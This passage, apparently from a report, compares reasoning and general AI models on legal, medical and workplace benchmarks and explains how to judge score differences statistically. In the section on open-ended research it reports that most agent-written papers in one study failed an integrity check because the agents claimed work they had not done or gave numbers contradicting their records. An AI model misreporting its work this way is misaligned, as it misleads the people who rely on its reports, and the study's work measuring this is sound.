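| GPT-4.1 | 36.5 | o3, high effort | 48.6 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.4 | o4-mini, high effort | 38.1 | +7.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 36.4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.9 | +4.5 |

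OpenAI released all four of its models in April 2025, so their age does not explain the differences, although size and training data might. DeepSeek-R1 does much worse here than on exams. The updated R1 scored 36.6%, about the same as GPT-4.1 and slightly less than a version of Qwen3-235B that has no thinking mode (38.3%). R1's 21-point lead over V3 on the Chinese judicial exam is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on open-ended legal questions.

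PRBench offers only weak evidence about effort levels because Akyürek and colleagues ran most reasoning models at their highest setting. Gemini 2.5 models did not score consistently higher with a fixed thinking budget than when they determined the length of their reasoning themselves. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation per answer, scored about 1 point higher than the standard versions on the full legal set (49.7% against 48.6% for o3, and 49.9% against 49.0% for GPT-5). If these figures are typical, switching from a general to a reasoning model improves PRBench scores much more than adding computation to a reasoning model that already reasons at length.

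Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has the best current score, 61.2%. Some recent models score surprisingly low. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1%, less than the much older o3, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.0%, compared with 58.8% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort and Fable 5.1 at "xhigh", so either the model or the setting could explain the drop. GPT-6.2 Astra probably knows at least as much law as o3 but writes answers that meet fewer of the marking criteria.

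### o1-preview, GPT-4 and physicians

Medicine has the most careful comparison with human professionals. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1-preview on several kinds of clinical problems that earlier studies had given to GPT-4 and physicians, and had physicians mark the answers.

| Task | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
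|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 70 difficult published cases | exact or very close diagnosis | 88.6% | 72.9% | — |
| Writing up the reasoning in 20 cases, at four stages each | perfect scores | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Managing 5 patients | median rubric score | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
| Diagnosing 6 landmark cases | median rubric score | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |

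The largest gain was in management, where the model had to recommend what to do next for a patient. This task was the least like an exam, and 25 experts had agreed on the rubrics. o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17 of the published cases, worse on 5 and equally well on 48.

On the six landmark cases, o1-preview had no clear advantage over GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues estimate its lead at 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from −19 to 28. GPT-4 already scored 92% on these cases, which left little room for improvement, and six cases were too few to reveal a small difference. The reasoning model also did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider when a patient first arrives. It included a median of 92% of them. It was only modestly better than GPT-4 overall at estimating the probability of a disease before and after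 a test.

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker because its results came from the earlier studies. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, describes them as "historical" controls. Different physicians may have applied the same rubric more or less strictly. That probably cannot explain the 47-point gap in management, but it makes the smaller gaps less certain. o1-preview is also about a year and a half newer than GPT-4, which further confounds the comparison.

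One experiment avoids the problem of different markers. For 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department, o1, GPT-4o and two senior physicians each suggested diagnoses from the written record at three points. Two other physicians rated the suggestions without knowing where they came from, and could rarely guess the source.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
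| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures show how often the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one. o1 also did better than GPT-4o overall, but Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. The advantage was thus greatest when the record contained the least information. Thinking cannot replace missing facts about a patient, but a broad knowledge of diseases helps a model list what might be wrong.

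In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release's reference to emergency room decisions, because the models gave second opinions on a diagnosis and did not manage patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, not what the final diagnosis is.

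### Reasoning effort and finished work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which professionals produce work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. Each task would take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional and picked the better one. Each comparison usually took more than an hour.

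OpenAI had one general model in the study, GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons with the human professional. Its three reasoning models won more often, with o4-mini at 29.1%, o3 at 35.2% and GPT-5 at 39.0%. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6%.

These win rates have a practical threshold. Suppose an expert has a model try a task once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the whole task in 404 minutes if the result is not good enough. These are the average times in GDPval. Ignoring the few minutes the model needs, the expected time is

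109 + (1 − win rate) × 404 minutes

The expert saves time only if the win rate exceeds 109 ÷ 404, or 27%. The expected time is 462 minutes with GPT-4o, which is longer than the expert would take alone, and 355 minutes with GPT-5. All three reasoning models exceed the threshold, although o4-mini only just does. The formula understates the models' benefit by assuming that the expert redoes the whole task after every loss, but it leaves out the consequences of a disastrous mistake. In a separate check, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

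Patwardhan and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort, and found that more effort improved the work of both. Comparing each model with itself avoids the confounding in a comparison with GPT-4o. The models could search the web and run code, so some of the extra effort may have gone into finding information and testing calculations.

Better prompting also helped. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a prompt that told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 points. Adding checks like these to a prompt might help a firm about as much as a higher effort setting, at less cost.

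### Effort in 2026 models

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests current models on the 220 tasks and gives them a command line and a web browser. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares pairs of submissions, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Four Claude models have results at both of their top two effort levels, "xhigh" and "max". The last column gives the share of comparisons that "max" is expected to win against "xhigh" on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

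| Model | "xhigh" | "max" | Difference | Expected wins for "max" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1742 | 1838 | +96 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1753 | 1830 | +77 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1836 | 1866 | +30 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1741 | 1767 | +26 | 54% |

Each rating has a margin of error of 18 to 27 points, so the first two gains are solid and the other two could be noise. Still, more effort can evidently improve finished work even near the top of the range, where it barely changed Fable 5.1's factual recall. An agent can use the extra computation to open another file or correct a chart.

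The ranking also differs from PRBench's. Fable 5.2 is ahead of Fable 5.1 here at both effort levels.

### Length and coverage

NAVER's work on KMed-31B showed that a model can gain points by writing more. Negative criteria only partly offset this, because an expert who writes a rubric in advance can penalise only the mistakes they foresee.

Among the models in PRBench, however, long answers did not guarantee high scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b wrote almost twice as much as the models with the best scores. Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in finance with much shorter answers. This shows that quality matters, but length could still affect scores. Testing this would require comparing long and short answers from the same model.

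Model judges may add their own bias if they are more lenient with long, confident answers. o4-mini's agreement with experts does not rule this out. Suppose all criteria have equal positive weights and a judge disagrees with the experts on 20% of them. If it wrongly marks half of those as met and the other half as unmet, the errors cancel out and the average score is correct. If it wrongly marks all of them as met, the score is 20 points too high, which is more than o3's lead over GPT-4.1. The agreement rate is 80% either way. Such errors distort a comparison only if the judge is more lenient with one model than with the other, which could easily happen if one writes longer answers. Akyürek and colleagues checked the judge only on answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

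Reasoning models may write longer final answers as well as longer chains of thought. A fair test of whether thinking improves rubric-marked work would vary the amount of thinking while keeping the final answer roughly the same length. None of the results from PRBench or GDPval come from such a test.

The human experts who judged work in GDPval also had preferences, often favouring Claude's work for its layout and GPT-5's for its accuracy. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

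Rubrics can also reward coverage over judgement, as the designer's second answer illustrates. Most of the criteria in the liquidity task require an item on a list. A senior banker might prefer an answer that names the one measure that matters and explains why, but that answer would lose marks for omitting the rest. Artificial Analysis describes a stricter rule in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, so one invented precedent would cancel all the points for thoroughness.

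### Files, tools and missing context

Akyürek and colleagues designed PRBench's questions to be answerable by reasoning alone. Lawyers and analysts rarely work that way, so the researchers also tested five models with web search on the hard subsets, in a single run.

| Model | Finance, search off → on | Law, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.336 → 0.347 | 0.352 → 0.398 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.314 → 0.333 | 0.325 → 0.374 |
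| GPT-5 | 0.394 → 0.382 | 0.377 → 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.323 → 0.290 | 0.294 → 0.281 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.266 → 0.207 | 0.297 → 0.255 |

Search raised the scores of o3 and Grok, especially in law, but lowered those of Claude and Gemini. Akyürek and colleagues say that some models relied too much on the search results and did not combine them into a coherent answer. More information therefore doesn't guarantee a better letter of advice, even though it clearly helped GPT-5 mini find facts in BrowseComp-Plus.

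GDPval is closer to ordinary work because about two thirds of its tasks come with at least one file, but its prompts explain exactly what to do, which a manager's email often does not. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, mainly because it could not work out the context. Models also won less often on tasks that take a professional longer. Tests that give complete instructions probably make all models look more useful than they are, and it is unclear whether vague instructions hurt reasoning models more or less than general ones.

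### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks diverging?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". If they are right, reasoning models' large gains in mathematics and programming are a poor guide to their value in professions where no program can check the answer.

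Their argument concerns AI research, not law or medicine. Most tests of whether AI can automate research use tasks with easily checked results, and AI has advanced quickly on these. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which Kapoor co-wrote, tested agents without such checks. It gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

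According to a *Nature* news report, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system used Claude Opus 4.8, and its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently.

Other studies also find that current agents fall well short in research. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to scientists' own work. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. This all-or-nothing marking is severe, as it was for the multi-part questions on the Chinese judicial exam. But 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, most often because the agent reported work it had not done or numbers that contradicted its records.

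The evidence that agents are weaker at open-ended research seems strong, but it is less certain that the gap is growing, because each of these studies describes a single point in time. Scores have also risen on professional work marked by experts or rubrics. The top score on PRBench's full legal set has risen from 50% to 61% in about a year, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval. These gains are hard to compare directly with gains on mathematics tests, because a rise of 11 points may not represent the same amount of progress on both.

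The physician study counts against a simple version of the argument, that reasoning models are strong only where answers are easy to verify, because o1-preview made its largest gain over GPT-4 in patient management. But these tasks are not fully open-ended. Once an expert has written the criteria, a language model can check them one at a time, and developers can train on them. A rubric makes part of a professional's judgement verifiable, but only the part that someone thought of beforehand, such as the designer's school run.

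A task can also be hard when its result is easy to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. A program could measure the improvement exactly, yet the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The need for a new idea may have mattered more here than the difficulty of marking.

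*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks in closed test environments miss much of what makes real tasks hard. It also finds that almost every published real-world test lacks something important, such as public logs or a record of when people stepped in to help.

The detail in the *Nature* report most relevant to test-time scaling is that the research system left much of its time and computation unused, so a larger budget would not have helped it. Some experts told *Nature* that tighter controls around the model would fix part of the problem, and Kapoor's team is still improving its setup.

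## How the gap has changed across model generations

In 2024, o1-preview was far better than GPT-4 at deciding what to do next for a patient. Whether an advantage like that lasts depends on what "lasting" means. It could mean that

- an early reasoning model, such as o1, stays ahead of general models that come out later;
- each new model still does better with thinking on than with thinking off; or
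- reasoning models keep the top scores.

General models can overtake older reasoning models even if the gap between models of the same year widens. For example, a general model released in 2026 could outperform o1 and still be further behind the best reasoning models of 2026 than GPT-4o was behind those of 2024.

### The head start of the first reasoning models

Developers had long improved general models by training them with more compute. One way to measure a reasoning model's advantage is therefore to ask how much more training compute a general model would need to match it. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this "compute-equivalent gain" for several early reasoning models. For o1 on the science test GPQA Diamond, the method was as follows:

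1. Plot the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute and fit an S-shaped curve.
2. Find the point on the curve where a general model would match o1's score.
3. Divide the training compute at that point by GPT-4o's.

Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o, but it had about the same effect as a training run nine times as large. The gains on two mathematics tests were equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

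Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with thinking on or off, to estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from thinking time. It assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Under that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off comes from training, and the further gain from turning thinking on comes from thinking time. The two contributed about equally to a total gain of around tenfold. Because the gains multiply, each was a factor of about 3.2.

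That split may overstate the effect of training. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from extra computation. The split also depends on the thinking budget, since larger budgets tended to produce larger gains.

Epoch AI calls all these estimates highly uncertain, and those for Claude ranged from 1 to 100. The group had few data points, guessed which general model each reasoning model was built on, and did not account for other improvements in training methods. None of the three tests covers law, medicine or finance. In the wider set of benchmarks in Epoch AI's database, about 10% showed essentially no gain from reasoning, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 points. Those with little gain included tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photo was taken.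 However, benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check, and such tasks suit reasoning models best.

General models could make up a ninefold head start through bigger or more efficient training runs, as long as developers kept building them.

### Two trends on one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number that can be used to compare models released years apart. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is otherwise arbitrary, so only differences between models and between rates of progress are meaningful.

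Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best general models. Each figure is the slope of a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The first line covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the second covers 10 general models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

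Progress since then has been at least as fast as the reasoning line predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. The line gives about 168 for that date, and the upper bound of its 90% prediction interval is 174.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had looked for the same break in four measures of progress. On three of them, including the index, separate lines for reasoning and general models gave the best predictions overall. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast. The fourth came from WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

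The faster pace is hard to credit to reasoning alone because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, developers scaled up reinforcement learning, computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. The date when progress sped up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

For professional work, the bigger concern is what the index measures. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, and that progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check. A single number can hide differences even between those two fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 for software. A high score also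 doesn't guarantee usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the group sets for an employee.

### General models after GPT-4.5

The line for general models stops in February 2025 because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, even GPT-4.1 and the original Kimi K2, which answer directly. Those two set no records, so they don't distort the reasoning line. The figure of 6 points a year for general models covers only the two years up to GPT-4.5.

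By then, developers had largely stopped building general models to compete for the top scores. *Exstill* (2026) notes that every frontier model now reasons and that the strongest open models think by default. Some current models have no setting to turn thinking off. Reasoning models hold the top scores partly because almost no general models compete with them.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough test of whether general models catch up with old reasoning models. At their earlier pace of 6 points a year, general models would have reached o1's score of 142.7 in spring 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 143.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) distinguishes it from GPT-5.5 Thinking. If it counts as a general model, general models roughly kept their earlier pace and took about 17 months to catch o1. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap,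 and a model named "Instant" may still sometimes reason before answering.

Meanwhile, the best reasoning models moved further ahead. In February 2025, o1 was 5 points above GPT-4.5, and in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 18 points above GPT-5.5 Instant. This comparison exaggerates the change, because GPT-4.5 was probably a very large model, whereas GPT-5.5 Instant is the model OpenAI gives free ChatGPT users.

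Pairs of related models give a better idea of how much reasoning adds on the index.

| Answers directly | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (Jul 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Jul 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (Jul 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |
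| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 143.6 | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | 158.7 | 15.1 |

The two models in each Chinese pair differ by about 6 points, which equals a year of progress on the general line or about five months on the reasoning line. OpenAI's pair differs by much more, but its two models may share little besides the name. Kimi K2 caught up faster, scoring slightly higher than R1 only six months after R1's release, though here too the uncertainty ranges overlap.

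### Learning from reasoning models

General models can catch up partly by training on correct chains of thought, or "reasoning traces", from reasoning models. A model distilled this way doesn't have to think at length before it answers. It may learn to include a few useful steps in its answer, or to immediately give an answer that its teacher needed thousands of tokens to find.

In an essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI gives the non-reasoning version of Grok-3 as a likely example, because it did well on the 2025 AIME competition. This score is only indirect evidence of how xAI trained the model.

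DeepSeek's general model also improved quickly. The version of V3 released in March 2025, two months after R1, scored 137.1 on the index, up from 133.1 for the original. This closed 60% of the gap between V3 and R1. Training on traces from R1 could easily explain the gain, but DeepSeek may have changed other things.

Some of this catching up depends on what counts as a general model. One trained on reasoning traces has had a form of reasoning training, and it often reasons in its visible answer. *SciML Agents* (2025), which tested models on differential equations, found that newer models work through intermediate steps more than earlier ones, which relied more on matching surface patterns. A separate thinking mode still helped, raising the accuracy of the tiny Qwen3-0.6B from 37% to 76% on the algebraic questions.

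General models may also improve without producing reasoning traces. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### Overtaking on specialist tests

Few specialist tests include both an early reasoning model and a much newer general one. The closest comparison is on PRBench's legal tasks, where the version of Qwen3-235B without a thinking mode narrowly beat the updated R1 of May 2025, but the two models probably came out only a couple of months apart. OpenAI's o3 scored about 10 points higher than both, so a general model can match one early reasoning model and still trail another.

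OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a combination of health tests, including HealthBench Professional. It is therefore almost certainly ahead of o1 on these tests. On the Epoch index, however, it is 15 points behind GPT-5.5, so the gap between answering quickly and thinking at length seems far smaller in health conversations than in mathematics and code.

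Targeted training could explain this. GPT-5.5 Instant did substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Training for consultations can raise HealthBench scores a great deal even without thinking, as it did for KMed-31B, partly by making answers longer. OpenAI is also describing its own product here.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows that comparisons between reasoning and general models can reverse depending on the models' ages. It rated models on nine qualities of emotional support. The reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4 Turbo, a general model released a few months earlier, on all nine, by an average of 0.85 points. But the reasoning models o3 and R1 did worse on all nine than the newer GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode, by an average of 0.81 points. The researchers first concluded that reasoning training made models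 worse at emotional support. They withdrew that claim after 11 comparisons, each of one model with thinking on and off, showed no effect.

Over shorter periods, early reasoning models keep their lead. On the detective puzzles of *Watson & Holmes* (2026), o1 scored 1.66. The best general model, GPT-4.1, was four months newer but scored 1.45, about the same as the average human player. Four months is little time to catch up, since the index suggests that a general model needs between six and seventeen.

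### Thinking within newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether turning on thinking adds less with each generation, as might be expected if general models absorb what reasoning models can do. GPT-5.4 still gained more than 6 points on medical questions from thinking at medium effort, but thinking brought no gain in the emotional support study.

In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, medical training of a single model widened the gap on both HealthBench tests but narrowed it on all four multiple-choice tests.

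One plausible explanation is that a model can learn to answer exam questions without thinking first more easily than it can learn to handle consultations, where thinking gives it a chance to notice what the patient has not mentioned. But NAVER trained the thinking and non-thinking versions on somewhat different material, so thinking may not account for the whole difference. The comparison also covers only one model family.

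### The falling cost of a given score

Early reasoning models became poor value mainly because of cheaper reasoning models, rather than general ones. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

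The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The cost falls 75-fold a year at first, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH-500, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

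*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the 13-fold figure on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of a good legal or medical answer may fall at a different rate.

If prices fall at an at all similar rate here, the extra cost of thinking will soon matter less. In *ActuBench*, thinking multiplied the cost of answering actuarial questions by about 2.5. Prices fall by that factor in a little over four months at 13-fold a year, and in about seven months at 4.7-fold. After that wait, an insurer could get answers with thinking for what answers without it cost today. Thinking may still cost about 2.5 times as much, since answers without it get cheaper too.

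Cheaper tokens, however, do little to reduce the cost of checking answers. Experts in GDPval took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work, so for such tasks a model that needs fewer corrections is worth far more than one that is a few cents cheaper per answer.

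## How to read a benchmark comparison

A claim that a reasoning model beats a general one is usually based on the difference between two benchmark scores. That difference can come from better reasoning, a larger token budget, a few lucky answers, test questions that appeared in the training data, a strict grading program or more frequent guessing. Readers can test most of these explanations with the published figures and a little arithmetic.

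### The system behind a score

Hariri and colleagues argue that a score measures a whole system, not just the model. The system includes the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, the token budget, any rule for stopping early or choosing among several answers, and the grading method. Changing any of these can change the score.

The token budget alone can have a large effect. Hariri and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b answer 186 competition mathematics problems 80 times each at three effort levels, with the same weights throughout.

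| Effort | Mean tokens per answer | Average accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,781 | 32.9% |
| Medium | 12,341 | 62.8% |
| High | 37,264 | 73.0% |

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b would score 17 points below a general model that scored 50% on these problems, and at high effort it would score 23 points above it. The gain from each additional 1,000 tokens fell from 2.8 points between low and medium effort to 0.4 between medium and high. About 16% of the high-effort answers reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, so a higher limit might have raised the high-effort score.

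The rule for choosing an answer matters too. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an Alibaba reasoning model. The same 9,600 answers yield all of these figures:

| What counts as success | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| All 80 answers are right | 43.3% |
| The answer with the highest average token probability is right | 65.8% |
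| One answer is right, on average | 75.6% |
| The most common answer is right | 78.3% |
| A checker that can see the reference answer picks a right one | 89.2% |
| At least one of the 80 answers is right (coverage) | 91.7% |

Only the figures from 65.8% to 78.3% describe answers that a user could receive. Coverage and the checker's score depend on knowing the reference answer, and the 43.3% measures how consistent the model is.

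Artificial Analysis publishes the number of questions, number of repeats, answer format and marking method for each of its tests. Its AA-AnalystAgent benchmark has 80 data analysis tasks and gives credit only if a model gets a task right on all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would earn credit only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Someone who compared that 59% with another model's single-attempt score would badly underrate the first model.

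Hariri and colleagues also want every score reported with all the computation behind it, including the tokens in discarded answers, the calls to any checker, and the work of deciding when to stop and which answer to return. Counting only the answers can be misleading, because some selection methods compare every answer with every other, which takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 answers.

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b reached 58.1% when it generated 80 answers and a second model scored them and picked the best. The 80 answers took about 142,000 tokens, not counting the tokens used by the second model. A single answer at medium effort reached 62.8% with about 12,000 tokens.

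Leading models with equal scores can also differ widely in cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra cost $3.26 a task, while Fable cost $7.63.

### How large a difference chance can produce

In one of the legal tasks that Yu and colleagues used, the model must decide whether a court opinion relies on statistical evidence. R1 scored 92.73% and V3 90.91%. The test has 55 questions, so R1 got 51 right and V3 got 50.

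When two models answer the same questions, a paired test can show whether a lead like this is larger than chance would produce. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help to separate the models. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss, and the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

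Suppose a model gains 3 points on a test of 100 questions when its thinking is turned on. The evidence for thinking is strongest if it corrected three answers and spoiled none. Even then, if thinking had no effect, each changed answer would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all three going the same way would be 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. The probability is 0.06 for five corrections with no spoiled answers, and 0.03 for six. A net gain of at least six questions is therefore needed for significance at the 0.05 level, however long the test is. That is 6 points on a test of 100 questions and 11 points on a test of 55.

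The required gain rises when some answers change in the other direction.

| Answers that thinking spoiled | Answers it must correct for p < 0.05 | Net gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |

Papers often publish only the net difference, from which a reader can calculate the smallest possible p-value but not the actual one. That minimum is enough to dismiss each gain of 1 to 4 points in *ActuBench* on its own, although several small gains in the same direction can still provide some evidence together.

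Other leads are far too large for chance. On the 200 Chinese multi-hop questions, R1 led V3 by about 27 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[0.717 × 0.283 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200] ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points, so the lead is more than five times its standard error. The result also survives the harshest reading of R1's apparently missing answers. If all 20 were wrong, R1 would still be 39 questions ahead, and p would be about 0.005 even if the two models had disagreed on as many questions as those scores allow.

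Collecting more answers to each question does not make up for having few questions. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems, 9,600 in all, but the 95% interval for the Qwen model's single-answer accuracy of 75.6% still ran from 68.8% to 82.2%. The repeated attempts give a very precise estimate of the model's accuracy on those 120 problems, but its accuracy on other competition problems is much less certain.

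Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If two equally good models are compared on 18 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). A single impressive result picked from a long table therefore deserves less trust than the same result from a study designed to test only that.

### Questions a model may have memorised

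Exam questions and their answers often circulate online, so they can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recognise the answer instead of working it out. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in MedQA, the set of US medical licensing questions.

Researchers took 100 questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. A model that works out the diagnosis or treatment should choose the new option, because the original answer is missing. A model that relies on familiar pairings of questions and answers is more likely to pick one of the remaining wrong options. The researchers prompted every model to reason step by step, so the general models could also write out their working.

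| Model | Type | Right before, out of 68 | Right after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | general | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article's text and table assign the drops differently among the three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but every general model dropped more than either reasoning model.

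One of the general models matched R1 on the original questions, with 63 of 68 correct. On the altered questions, R1 got 57 right and the general model got 40, a gap of 25 percentage points that did not appear on the original exam. Checking for memorised answers can therefore strengthen the case for reasoning models as well as weaken it.

With 68 questions, small differences are uncertain. R1's drop of six questions is barely significant under the exact test, and only if none of its wrong answers became right after the change. The difference between o3-mini's loss of 11 questions and the least affected general model's loss of 18 could be due to chance. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so the intervals seem to come from a slightly different set of questions.

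The drops that Bedi and colleagues interpret as a sign of pattern matching could have causes other than memorised questions. The altered task is harder even for someone who has never seen the exam. A doctor can answer the original question by choosing the most plausible option, even if unsure of it, but to choose "None of the other answers" the doctor has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Models may also have learned that such an option is rarely correct. Making the same change to newly written questions, which no model could have memorised, would help to separate these explanations. If the general models' scores fell just as much on these questions, memorisation would not explain the drop.

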